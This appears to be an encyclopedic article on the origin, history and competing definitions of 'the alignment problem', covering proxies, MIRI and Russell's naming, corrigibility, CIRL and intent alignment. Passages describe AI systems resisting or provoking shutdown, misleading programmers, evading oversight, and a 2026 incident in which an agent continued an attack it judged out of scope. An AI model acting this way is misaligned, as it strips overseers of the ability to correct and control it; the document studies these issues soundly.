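# The phrase "the alignment problem": its origin, its definitions and its spread across disciplines

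## What the alignment problem is

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people want. Designers can rarely tell a system everything they care about, so they give it a goal they can write down, and the system may pursue that goal at the expense of what they wanted. A mismatch between what people intended and what a system pursues or does is called misalignment. AI researchers have used the name "the alignment problem" since about 2014, often in the older, longer form "value alignment". Economists, philosophers, companies and governments have since adopted the phrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

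### Objective functions and proxies

An objective function is a formula that designers build a system to maximize or minimize. For a chess program, the formula can be as short as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. If the owner only wants to win, this formula leaves nothing out, so a program that gets better at maximizing it also gets better at the task.

Few tasks outside games are so tidy, and designers usually have to settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot measure directly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) discusses the example of predictive policing, where software advises a police force on where to send its patrols. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the designers train the model on records of past arrests. Arrests are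 a better measure of where the police have been than of where crimes have happened. A heavily patrolled district yields more arrests, the model marks it as high-risk, the force sends more patrols, and the next batch of data confirms the forecast. Nothing in the model distinguishes arrests from crime, so its calculations treat the proxy as the objective.

Recommendation software is the other standard case. Quanta Magazine reported in 2020 that YouTube had set its recommendation algorithm to maximise viewing time, and that users and computer scientists had noticed its suggestions growing more extreme. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and one researcher who watched footage of campaign rallies was then shown videos denying the Holocaust. These are individual reports, not measurements, but they illustrate the weakness of viewing time as a proxy, since it is easy to count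 but only loosely tied to whether watching does people any good.

### Principals and agents

Economists knew of the related principal-agent problem long before AI researchers named the alignment problem. It is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your aims (as the principal) rather than their own. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters have it with politicians. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, so she rewards what she can measure. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit, for example, has a reason to put off repairs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the alignment problem, from an economic perspective, as a form of principal-agent problem in which the designer or user is the principal and the AI system is the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links the two problems through proxies,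 because in both settings an agent that optimises the measurable quantity can drift away from what the principal wanted.

The fit is not exact, because a human agent has desires of her own, whereas LaCroix holds that an AI system has no values except the objective function its makers gave it. On this account, conflict arises because nobody manages to write that function completely. This seems too simple for systems that learn, since training can leave a system with a different goal from the one its makers wrote. Researchers later distinguished these two failures as problems of outer and inner alignment. LaCroix's other borrowing from economics holds up better. Between people, a shared goal does not guarantee a good result if one party knows things the other does not. Similarly, a perfectly written objective still leaves a problem if nobody can check what the system is doing.

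### Russell's argument about missing variables

A small omission in the objective can matter a great deal because a system may alter things its objective does not mention. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and lead author of a widely used AI textbook. He made it in a short comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a sceptical discussion of fears about intelligent machines.

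Suppose a system's objective depends on only some of the variables its choices affect. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, claimed that the system will often push the other variables to extremes, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

The system pushes unscored variables to extremes because they are connected to the scored ones. A variable left out of the score can still help produce one that is included, or compete with it for time, money or space. If giving up a little of the unscored variable yields a little more of the scored one, the system gives it up, and keeps doing so until it meets some limit. The system need not be malicious or stupid to do this. In another essay for Edge, the website that published his comment and Lanier's piece,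 Russell observed that a machine can become better at making decisions without making better decisions. A stronger optimiser with the same faulty objective gets closer to the faulty optimum.

In an invented example, a courier firm uses a program to schedule its deliveries and scores each plan by parcels delivered per hour. Driving at 50 km/h delivers 40 parcels an hour, and driving at 80 km/h delivers 46. The score has no term for speed, so the faster plan scores higher and the program chooses it, even for streets with schools.

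The firm notices and changes the score to deduct one parcel for every 4 km/h above 50. The fast plan is 30 km/h over, so it loses 7.5 parcels and now scores 38.5. The slow plan still scores 40, so the scheduler chooses it. If the deduction were one parcel for every 5 km/h, the plans would tie, and at one for every 6 the fast plan would win again with 41. Setting the deduction is a trade-off between objectives. The firm knows both its goals but cannot fully achieve both, so it must decide how much of one to give up for the other.

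Before the change, the firm had no such decision to make because the score did not include speed. The fix worked only because someone noticed the missing term. Another plan might keep to 50 km/h but deliver 44 parcels by having drivers leave them at the gate without ringing. The corrected score would rank that plan first, and the firm would find out what else it had left out of the score when parcels started to go missing.

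Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised the argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a proxy that counts only J of them, with J smaller than L. Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and raise its score. It would therefore not yet have reached the best state for the proxy.

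The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. If the designers score only revenue and engagement, the highest score comes from setting each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. Compared with the even split, the score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to the same 14.1. In the paper's run, which starts from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, total utility rises for a while before it falls below its starting level. That early rise is a problem in practice, because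 anyone who checks the system in its first weeks will see an improvement.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is unbounded. Roughly, the available resources must not allow gains in some attributes to make up for an endless fall in another. If that holds, and an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

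How much of this applies to real systems is less clear. The theorems assume that the proxy never changes and that the robot optimises it fully. A courier firm can rewrite its score, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who updates the proxy at intervals can end up better off. Russell also wrote "often", not "always". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, says that his claim is not immediately obvious but is likely to hold where the objective maximises or minimises some variable. The post adds that even an instruction to hold a variable at an ordinary value can be dangerous, since in an uncertain world a system can reduce variation by taking control of whatever causes it.

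Writing longer lists doesn't solve the problem either. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that when asked what they want from a self-driving car, people say "collision avoidance". A car designed for that goal drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

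### Four questions to ask of the phrase

"Aligned" describes a relation, so a sentence that calls a system aligned is incomplete until it names the other side. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, reduce the matter to two questions, about the thing that has to match and the thing it has to match with. The courier's case needs two more. The full set is:

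1. What is being aligned?
2. With what?
3. Who decides?
4. What would show failure?

In the courier's case, the thing to be aligned could be the scheduling program or the whole business, including its drivers, pay scheme and delivery promises. It could be aligned with the firm's instructions, the firm's unstated intentions, its customers' interests, or human values at large. Writers often don't specify which they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the alignment literature for tending to use "values" without defining the word. Without a definition, critics sometimes assume that researchers want to install one moral code in every machine. Russell rejects this charge in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, where he says he knows of nobody in the field who believes in a single universal set of values to install.

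The third question is LaCroix's main concern. He separates those who build, deploy, use or profit from a system from those it only affects, and argues that a system can be well aligned for one group and misaligned for another. The courier firm set the deduction for speed, although the people on the pavement had more at stake and no say in it. For LaCroix, the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

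Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a bad outcome does not by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. Intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards, so almost any harm can be called "unintended", and a claim of misalignment that nothing could refute explains very little. Großmann proposes fixing the target first and then comparing the system's behaviour with it. He takes this approach from the law of negligence, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. He cites a 2026 case in which AI agents from OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope and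 that it should continue anyway, which is evidence of misalignment regardless of how much damage followed.

People who skip these questions can agree on the wording and still be working on different problems. Jha and colleagues find three ideals behind the phrase. Some researchers consider a system aligned if it reliably does the task its developers set. Others ask whether a system, once in use, worsens undesirable social trends such as misinformation or inequality. A third group wants to be sure that very capable future systems will not pursue goals that lead them to take control from humans.

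A single change can count as progress for one group and as a setback for another. Researchers worried about misinformation have reason to welcome work that makes a language model less prone to invent facts. Those worried about an AI takeover may object, because a model with more accurate information, including about its own situation, may be better at evading oversight. Jha and colleagues concede that some measures, such as filtering training data, serve more than one ideal with few drawbacks. Their argument is conceptual and they do not measure how often the ideals conflict, so it supports the claim that conflicts exist better than any claim that they are common.

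*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, describes the field's terminology as inconsistent and imprecise, though understandably so given how varied the research is. The imprecision matters more when funding and law depend on the terms. A funder who budgets for "alignment" because she wants to prevent an AI takeover may end up paying for better instruction-following. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", and Jha and colleagues point out that its auditing provisions do not distinguish between the different ideals of alignment. One auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias while another tests whether it can copy itself to new machines, each believing that the law requires their test.

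## Who first used the words, 1960 to 2015

Some of this vagueness dates from the phrase's origin. For more than fifty years, people worried about machines with the wrong goals without calling it an alignment problem. Meanwhile, biologists, linguists and business scholars used the phrase for unrelated problems in their own fields. Lasting use of the phrase for the worry about machines began in 2014. People still disagree about who first used it this way, partly because the rival claims concern slightly different phrases.

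### The idea under other names

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the best-known early warning of the problem, though he did not name it. In 1960 he wrote in the journal *Science* about machines that work too fast for anyone to step in once they have started. Before using one, he argued, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger he described arises when the purpose is wrong and nobody can interrupt the machine, whereas the owner of a slower machine can switch it off. Wiener attributed much of the trouble to communication. He expected disappointing results when two parties with little in common work towards a shared purpose and one of them has an incomplete account of it.

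Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, introduced the term "Friendly AI" in about 2001. He called a machine "Friendly" if its goals would lead it to benefit humanity however intelligent it became, whether or not it was polite. A reader commenting on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) recalled that the gap between the technical and the ordinary meaning confused people, and that Yudkowsky at some point switched to "aligned". This is one person's memory, and the reader admitted that the switch is hard to trace. "Friendly AI" still reached the mainstream, and the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook mentioned it.

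Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, preferred "the control problem". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he asked how the builders of a machine far more intelligent than themselves could stop it from acting against their interests. He treated this as a principal-agent problem between people and the machine, separate from the familiar one between those who pay for a project and those who carry it out. The builders could limit the machine's abilities or shape its goals, and only the second approach resembles what people later called alignment.

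In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares object to the word "control" because it suggests building a machine with bad aims and then forcing it to behave. They want a machine that has no bad aims to begin with.

Historians now apply the phrase "the alignment problem" to worries that predate it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI threatens human survival, presents the alignment problem as a refinement of fears in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The chapter describes most thinking before 2000 as very speculative. Its account is reasonable as a history of the idea, but it doesn't show where the phrase came from, because none of those three writers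 used it.

### The words with other meanings

Biologists align two sequences of DNA or protein by writing them one above the other so that matching letters fall in the same column. Without gaps, GATTACA and GATACA match in only three columns. With a gap after the first T of the shorter sequence, they match in six. Humberto Carrillo and David Lipman used the phrase in the title of their 1988 paper, *The Multiple Sequence Alignment Problem in Biology*. The problem is to find the best arrangement of several sequences at once.

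In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM aligned the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, so that the English "not" might go with the French "ne" and "pas". Natalya Noy and Mark Musen's PROMPT software (2000) aligned ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of concepts and the relations between them. For example, one hospital's database may list "physician" where another lists "doctor", and the software helps its user match them.

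Business scholars used "alignment" more loosely. In *Strategic Alignment* (1993), John Henderson and N. Venkatraman wrote about the fit between a company's strategy and its computing. This is the closest of the older meanings to the one in AI, because one side is supposed to serve the other and a firm that gets it wrong loses money. Biologists and translators only want the best pairing of two existing sequences or texts. AI designers have a harder job than any of them, because they have to match a system to what people want, and nobody has written that down.

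Nothing in the accounts of 2014 suggests that AI researchers took the word from any of these fields. The older meanings matter mainly to people searching for the phrase's origin, because "alignment problem" also appears in papers that have nothing to do with machines pursuing the wrong goals.

### User-agent value alignment, 2002 to 2004

The two histories first overlapped in 2002, at a symposium of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. The contents list for the symposium, *Safe Learning Agents*, includes Daniel Shapiro and Ross Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002), along with papers on safe control, an assistant for car drivers and how monkeys learn safely.

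Shapiro and Schachter begin with the principal-agent problem, which they describe as delegating without trust. Shareholders and managers may want different things, but they describe the job in similar terms, since both know what profit is. Shapiro and Schachter consider a case where the two sides have no such terms in common, because the principal is the user of a machine that can perceive only a few things and take only a few actions. The user and the machine share no "problem frame", so she cannot simply reward it for what she cares about.

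Suppose a woman looking after her sick father wants him to sleep well without a large gas bill. Her heating controller measures the temperature of his room and turns the boiler up or down. It can't measure sleep, so telling it to maximise sleep would be useless. But she can rate each night out of 10. She gives 3 to a night at 16 degrees, 8 to a night at 19 degrees, and 5 to a night at 22 degrees, when he wakes up thirsty and the gas costs more. If the controller uses her ratings as its objective function, it will set the room to 19 degrees, as she would have done.

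This translation works only if the temperature reflects everything the boiler does to her father. Suppose the boiler can reach 19 degrees slowly and quietly or quickly and noisily. She would give the quiet night 8 and the noisy one 4, but the controller measures the same temperature in both, so it scores them equally. She could add a microphone and include noise in the objective, or she could disconnect the fast setting. Either change would make the controller's score match hers again.

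Shapiro and Schachter's result is more general. They identify conditions that are necessary for trust between such different parties, and they prove that it is always possible to create them. Their proof is constructive, so it also shows how to create them. Without these conditions the user has no basis for trusting the machine, but a machine that meets them will not necessarily behave well. Shapiro and Schachter therefore also draw distinctions that let the user rank how good she can expect the machine's behaviour to be.

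This paper gives unusually clear answers to three of the four questions to ask of "aligned". The machine's values have to match the user's, and the user decides. The fourth answer is less complete, because she can use a ranking of expected quality to choose between machines but not to tell when one has failed. The setting is also easy, since there is a single user whose interests settle the matter and the machine has too few actions available to be much of a threat to her.

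Shapiro had been working on the subject since at least 1997, when Schoppers and Shapiro published *Designing Embedded Agents to Optimize End-User Objectives*. After the 2002 paper, Shapiro and Gervasio planned, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, to combine an agent that chooses between its skills by a numerical score with an interface that adapts to its user. They wanted to help people communicate their goals and preferences, so that the agent's choices would be consistent with theirs.

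A follow-up paper in 2004 came close to the later language of AI alignment. It started from the premise that people hesitate to use autonomous systems because they think them risky. Engineers usually blamed the systems' lack of skill, but the paper attributed the problem to communication, as Wiener had. It argued that an agent with a better representation of its user's interests would make choices without unintended effects. It proposed a method for "aligning agent held objective functions with human utility" and claimed that the resulting agents would provably act in their users' best interests.

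Russell asked for provably aligned machines ten years later. His request closely resembles the two papers, but nobody has shown that he had read either. Few others had read them, and one later count found only 18 citations of the 2002 paper.

### October 2014 to January 2015

In the autumn of 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that Yudkowsky had co-founded, still called its subject "Friendly AI". On 18 October, in a post titled *New paper* (2014), it announced a paper on corrigibility, which it described as a new problem area in Friendly AI research. An AI system is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it. Robert Miles had suggested the word "corrigibility" in an online discussion that May.

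*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) appeared in the proceedings of an AAAI workshop in January 2015. It studies a machine with a shutdown button. To take invented numbers, suppose the machine scores 10 if it carries on and 4 if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. Its expected score is 7. If it can block the button by giving up 1 point, it will score 9, so it has a reason to block it. Raising the score for shutting down to 15 gives the machine a reason to get the button pressed instead. Its expected score is now 12.5, but with a little effort it can get 15 by provoking someone to press the button. The paper examines a correction that keeps the two scores equal. This removes both incentives, but the machine will then not give up even a fraction of a point to make sure that other machines it builds obey the button.

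They use the word "aligned" when explaining why penalties are not enough. Programmers could deduct points for deception, but a machine that still stood to gain by misleading them would have a reason to look for a trick that their definition of deception had missed. That reason alone, they argue, means that the machine's interests are not aligned with the programmers', even if it never finds a trick. "Aligned" here describes what a system has reason to do, so good behaviour can't establish it. A machine that has failed to find a trick may behave in the same way as one that never had a reason to look.

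Russell's Edge comment, in which he warned about missing variables, came next. He wrote that a system's utility function (its scoring of outcomes) may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He wanted the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and to build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He then wrote that "we will need to solve the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, put these passages on its website, including the exact words. Russell did not define the phrase, and he wrote "the" as if the problem already had this name or the name explained itself.

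Russell's essay is usually dated 14 November 2014, which is also the date of the Edge discussion it belongs to. A reader at the time remarked that Russell's comment had appeared much later than the others. It was public by 8 December, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported on it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

The exact date of Russell's essay matters because MIRI was changing its own terminology in the same weeks. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later looked into the drafts of MIRI's research agenda and found that they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. He added that MIRI was already using phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before that. The drafts may have changed before Russell's essay was public, so MIRI's staff may not have copied the word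 from it. Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly, which would fit either order of events.

In an online discussion of Russell's essay, one reader proposed that MIRI present its work as the "AI value alignment problem" or the "AI goal alignment problem". The reader reasoned that companies with trading software that rewrites itself would want to know that it would still try to make them a profit, and would find this description more appealing than an institute for friendliness. In this proposal, alignment means a match with the owner's aims, whatever they are, rather than with Russell's "values of the human race".

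MIRI made the change public on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, which introduced a report whose title began with "Aligning".

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

In MIRI's report *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They also set out three challenges. The copy on MIRI's website cites reports from 2015, so some of its wording may be later than December 2014.

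The system has to reliably pursue whatever goals it is given. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a search program that two researchers had asked to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The goals also have to be good. A machine told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because its designers meant "without doing anything bad" but did not say so. Finally, the system has to cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes, which is the problem of corrigibility.

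Only the second of these is mainly about values. Soares and Fallenstein call it the value learning problem because they think it is hopeless to write out everything people intend, and they propose that the machine learn it from examples. But a machine that has seen many happy people labelled "good" might conclude that people value human-shaped objects that look happy, and start building animatronic figures. It would also not be enough for the machine to work out what its designers had meant, because it might not act on that knowledge, just as people understand that sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

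Bensinger recalled that MIRI dropped "value" and chose "AI alignment" because it did not want people to mistake the value learning problem for the whole alignment problem. The report supports his account, since one section covers value learning and most of the technical questions belong to the other two challenges.

Bensinger also found "value alignment" confusing, because it can suggest that people and machines both have values that must be brought together, whereas in ordinary speech only people have values. He thought "goals" or "preferences" were more neutral words for a machine. Shapiro and Schachter had described their problem in the way he wanted to avoid, with a user and a machine that have "different value structures". The objection applies less to Russell's use of the phrase. In his example, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that she sometimes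 wants coffee, without learning to want it itself. Russell's slides on the Future of Life Institute's website list this method, inverse reinforcement learning, under the heading "Value alignment" and describe it as learning a reward function by observing another agent's behaviour.

The shorter name, "AI alignment", leaves out what the system should be aligned with. "Value alignment" at least states that the system should match values, though not whose. Soares and Fallenstein specified the target in their title but left much about it unsettled. They write that the machine should learn the preferences of its operators, then add in a footnote that these could instead be the preferences of all humans or of all sapient creatures.

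For a while, "alignment" was the name of a field and "value alignment" was the name of one area near or within it. Both terms appear in *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a MIRI grant proposal with Russell as lead researcher and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI as his collaborator. It has no date, but they probably wrote it between March 2015, when LaVictoire joined MIRI, and the summer of 2016, when the first milestone falls. The proposal refers to a "long-term AI alignment community" that includes MIRI and the groups at Oxford and Cambridge, and it mentions Russell's projects in "the related area of value alignment".

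### The rival claims

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky credit their own group's 2014 paper on corrigibility with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". But the version in the workshop proceedings never uses the phrase "alignment problem", though it contains "aligned" twice. MIRI had put a version online in October 2014, and MIRI's announcement used the term "Friendly AI". That version probably didn't contain the new term either, since the authors would have had to remove it by January, just after MIRI had adopted the word "alignment". Soares and Yudkowsky may have been thinking of *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI released in December.

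The case for Russell is stronger. An early online guide to the field credits him with "value alignment problem", but the host of an event where he spoke asked him about the name and later wrote that Russell said he had not coined it. It is unclear from this second-hand account whether the host asked about that phrase or the shorter one.

| Claim | Evidence from documents | Recollections | Exact phrase |
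|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and Schachter, 2002 | Title and abstract on matching a machine's values to its user's | None that links them to the events of 2014 | "Value alignment" in the title; no "alignment problem" in the title or abstract |
| Russell, November 2014 | His Edge essay, which FHI copied | Bensinger remembers Russell suggesting the term to MIRI; an event host reports that Russell denies coining it | "The value alignment problem" |
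| Soares and colleagues, 2014 to 2015 | The proceedings text, and an announcement that refers to Friendly AI | Soares and Yudkowsky credit this paper | "Aligned" only |
| MIRI, November to December 2014 | The title of Soares and Fallenstein's report; Bensinger's dates for the drafts | Bensinger explains why MIRI left out "value"; a Language Log reader credits Yudkowsky or his circle | "Aligned" and "superintelligence alignment", but no "alignment problem" |

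Shapiro and Schachter wrote about value alignment between a person and a machine twelve years before anyone else in the table, but there is no sign in the documents that later authors got the word from them. Russell's essay contains the earliest use in the table of "the value alignment problem" for AI. His reported denial is compatible with that, since he could have heard the phrase in conversation and been the first to publish it. MIRI has the best claim to having made "alignment", without "value", the name of a field. It is still unknown who first wrote "the alignment problem" on its own.

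## How AI researchers defined the phrase, 2016 to 2020

By 2016 several groups said they were working on alignment, but they had described success only loosely. Over the next five years researchers proposed at least six definitions, which can differ on whether an ordinary mistake, such as a booking error, counts as an alignment failure.

Definitions of alignment differ on whether an AI is misaligned when it tries to do what its user wants but fails through ignorance. Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book her a Friday flight to London. She wants to land at Gatwick because her sister lives nearby, but the assistant doesn't know about the sister. It assumes she would rather save money and books a cheaper flight to Heathrow.

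### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), by Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, gave the most mathematical definition. It defined the value alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. The researchers started from inverse reinforcement learning, the method in Russell's coffee example, but argued that a robot learns poorly what a person wants if it only watches her. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare packets. They wanted a definition that gives the person a reason to teach the robot and gives the robot a reason to ask her questions.

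The game has these elements:

- a set of possible states of the world, with probabilities for how the game starts
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted
- a reward function with a parameter, θ (theta), that describes what the human wants
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones

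The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value of θ and can learn more from her actions. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot has no separate goal. The best solution is the pair of strategies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward.

In the paper's example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It watches her make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

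Say θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that she favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and will make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

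They also tested teaching in a simulation where a human steers a robot around a grid, and the robot must later find the valuable squares alone. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to inform it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward.

The robot's uncertainty also bears on the shutdown button that MIRI had studied. In slides for a talk, Russell argued that a robot unsure of the true objective has reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the owner can tell which case it is and will press the button only in the bad one, letting her decide is worth 6 on average. The argument depends on her judging correctly. A robot that was certain of the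 objective would gain nothing by letting her decide.

In the flight case, if the right flight is worth 10 points to the traveller, the wrong one is worth 2, and the assistant is 80% sure she wants Heathrow, then booking Heathrow is worth 8.4 points on average. Asking first is worth 9 if the irritation of being asked takes off 1 point, so the assistant should have asked. If it had been 95% sure, booking at once would have been worth 9.6 and so the right choice, even though it turned out badly.

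Either way she loses 8 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this loss "regret", the difference between the reward the robot would earn if it knew θ and the reward it does earn. By their definition, the assistant has the right aim but has not finished learning her values. Regret measures how far it falls short, which is more informative than just calling it aligned or misaligned.

These clear answers depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one human, that she knows exactly what she wants, and that her wants never change. The paper also treats the robot's ignorance as the whole problem, a view that researchers soon came to doubt. The paper's reasoning is that designers who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in.

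### Good outcomes from advanced AI

Yudkowsky used the phrase much more broadly in the early online guide that credited Russell with "value alignment problem". The copy on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write, defines AI alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced machines so that "running them produces good real-world outcomes". The guide describes both "advanced agent" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. An earlier version called the subject "value alignment theory", but the later wording uses Russell's phrase only for the main subproblem, matching an AI system's preferences with human preferences, possibly idealised.

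The guide compares alignment to pointing a rocket. A rocket has to point somewhere, and choosing the direction is part of building it. The guide objects to the term "control", much as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book's supplement. It also objects to "safety", because the word suggests something engineers add afterwards, whereas nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" to keep bridges from falling down. On this view, an engineer's work on a powerful machine includes getting good outcomes from it.

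Under a literal reading of this definition, the assistant's booking is a failure of alignment, whatever caused the mistake, because the traveller ended up at the wrong airport. But Yudkowsky was writing about far more capable machines and did not specify what counts as "advanced", so it is unclear whether he would include such a small error by such a limited system.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the broad sense covered too much. He asked whether it would include making an AI system better at predicting the world, since better predictions usually lead to better outcomes. If so, alignment research would include nearly all AI research. Defenders of the broad sense, which some call "outcome alignment", reply that people ultimately care about outcomes. A narrower concept may be easier to define, but researchers could achieve it and still get a disaster. This is a fair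 reason to keep the broad goal in mind, though it doesn't help decide which research counts as alignment work.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In April 2018, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. Christiano acknowledged that this definition was much narrower than some others. It covers getting a system to try to do the right thing, but not working out what the right thing is.

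He compared an aligned system to a human assistant who is doing her best. She might misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that her employer would mind it. She could even build a misaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes would not make her misaligned, because the word describes her motives, not her knowledge or ability. Teaching her more about her employer would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned.

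One of his examples is very close to the flight case. A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop for some, but H prefers oranges. A's errand can be described as trying to get what H wants, whatever that is, or as trying to get apples, which H does not want. Christiano's definition uses the first description, so A is aligned. By the same reasoning, the flight assistant is aligned because it set out to book whichever flight the traveller wanted.

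According to Christiano, an aligned system would also try to ask questions when H would want it to, weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying an interruption would be. It could also misjudge this and still be aligned. But an assistant that avoided asking because it did not care about the answer would be misaligned, even if it made the same booking.

This makes misalignment hard to detect. The traveller can see that she has a ticket to Heathrow, but not what the assistant was trying to do. Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise" and admitted it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He found "what H wants" even more troublesome and considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

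Rohin Shah, a researcher at Berkeley, saw an advantage in separating motivation from competence. He expected a well-meaning but incompetent system to make mostly small mistakes, whereas a system that competently pursued a slightly wrong objective could do enormous damage. A critic in the same discussion replied that this separation treated some urgent problems as matters of competence, such as the risk that a system trying to help might give people a persuasive but wrong moral argument and so corrupt the values it was supposed to serve. Christiano agreed that a definition should not settle which problems matter most, and he regretted calling the problems he left out less urgent.

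The name "intent alignment" does not appear in his 2018 post. He used it in a December 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He also said there that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. Taken literally, this would make a pocket calculator misaligned, since it isn't trying to do anything. His 2018 post avoids that result by noting that alignment may not be a meaningful question for very limited systems.

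### Behaviour that matches the user's intentions

In November 2018 a group mostly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defined alignment by what a system does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) posed the "agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". A solution is a policy that produces such behaviour. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's next actions, given everything it has done and observed.

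By this standard the booking counts against the assistant, because the traveller intended to fly to Gatwick and it sent her to Heathrow. Leike and colleagues also observe that a more capable agent may behave in a more aligned way because it is better at avoiding unsafe situations, although it may also behave in more surprising ways. Under Christiano's definition, extra competence could not make an assistant more aligned.

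The disagreement between the two definitions reverses for an assistant that books Gatwick because it earns a commission on Gatwick tickets. The traveller gets the flight she intended, but the assistant is misaligned by Christiano's definition because it was not trying to serve her. Leike and colleagues would not object to that booking. They could still fault the assistant's policy, because it covers every situation the assistant might meet, including one where the next customer wants Heathrow. Testers can try only some of those situations.

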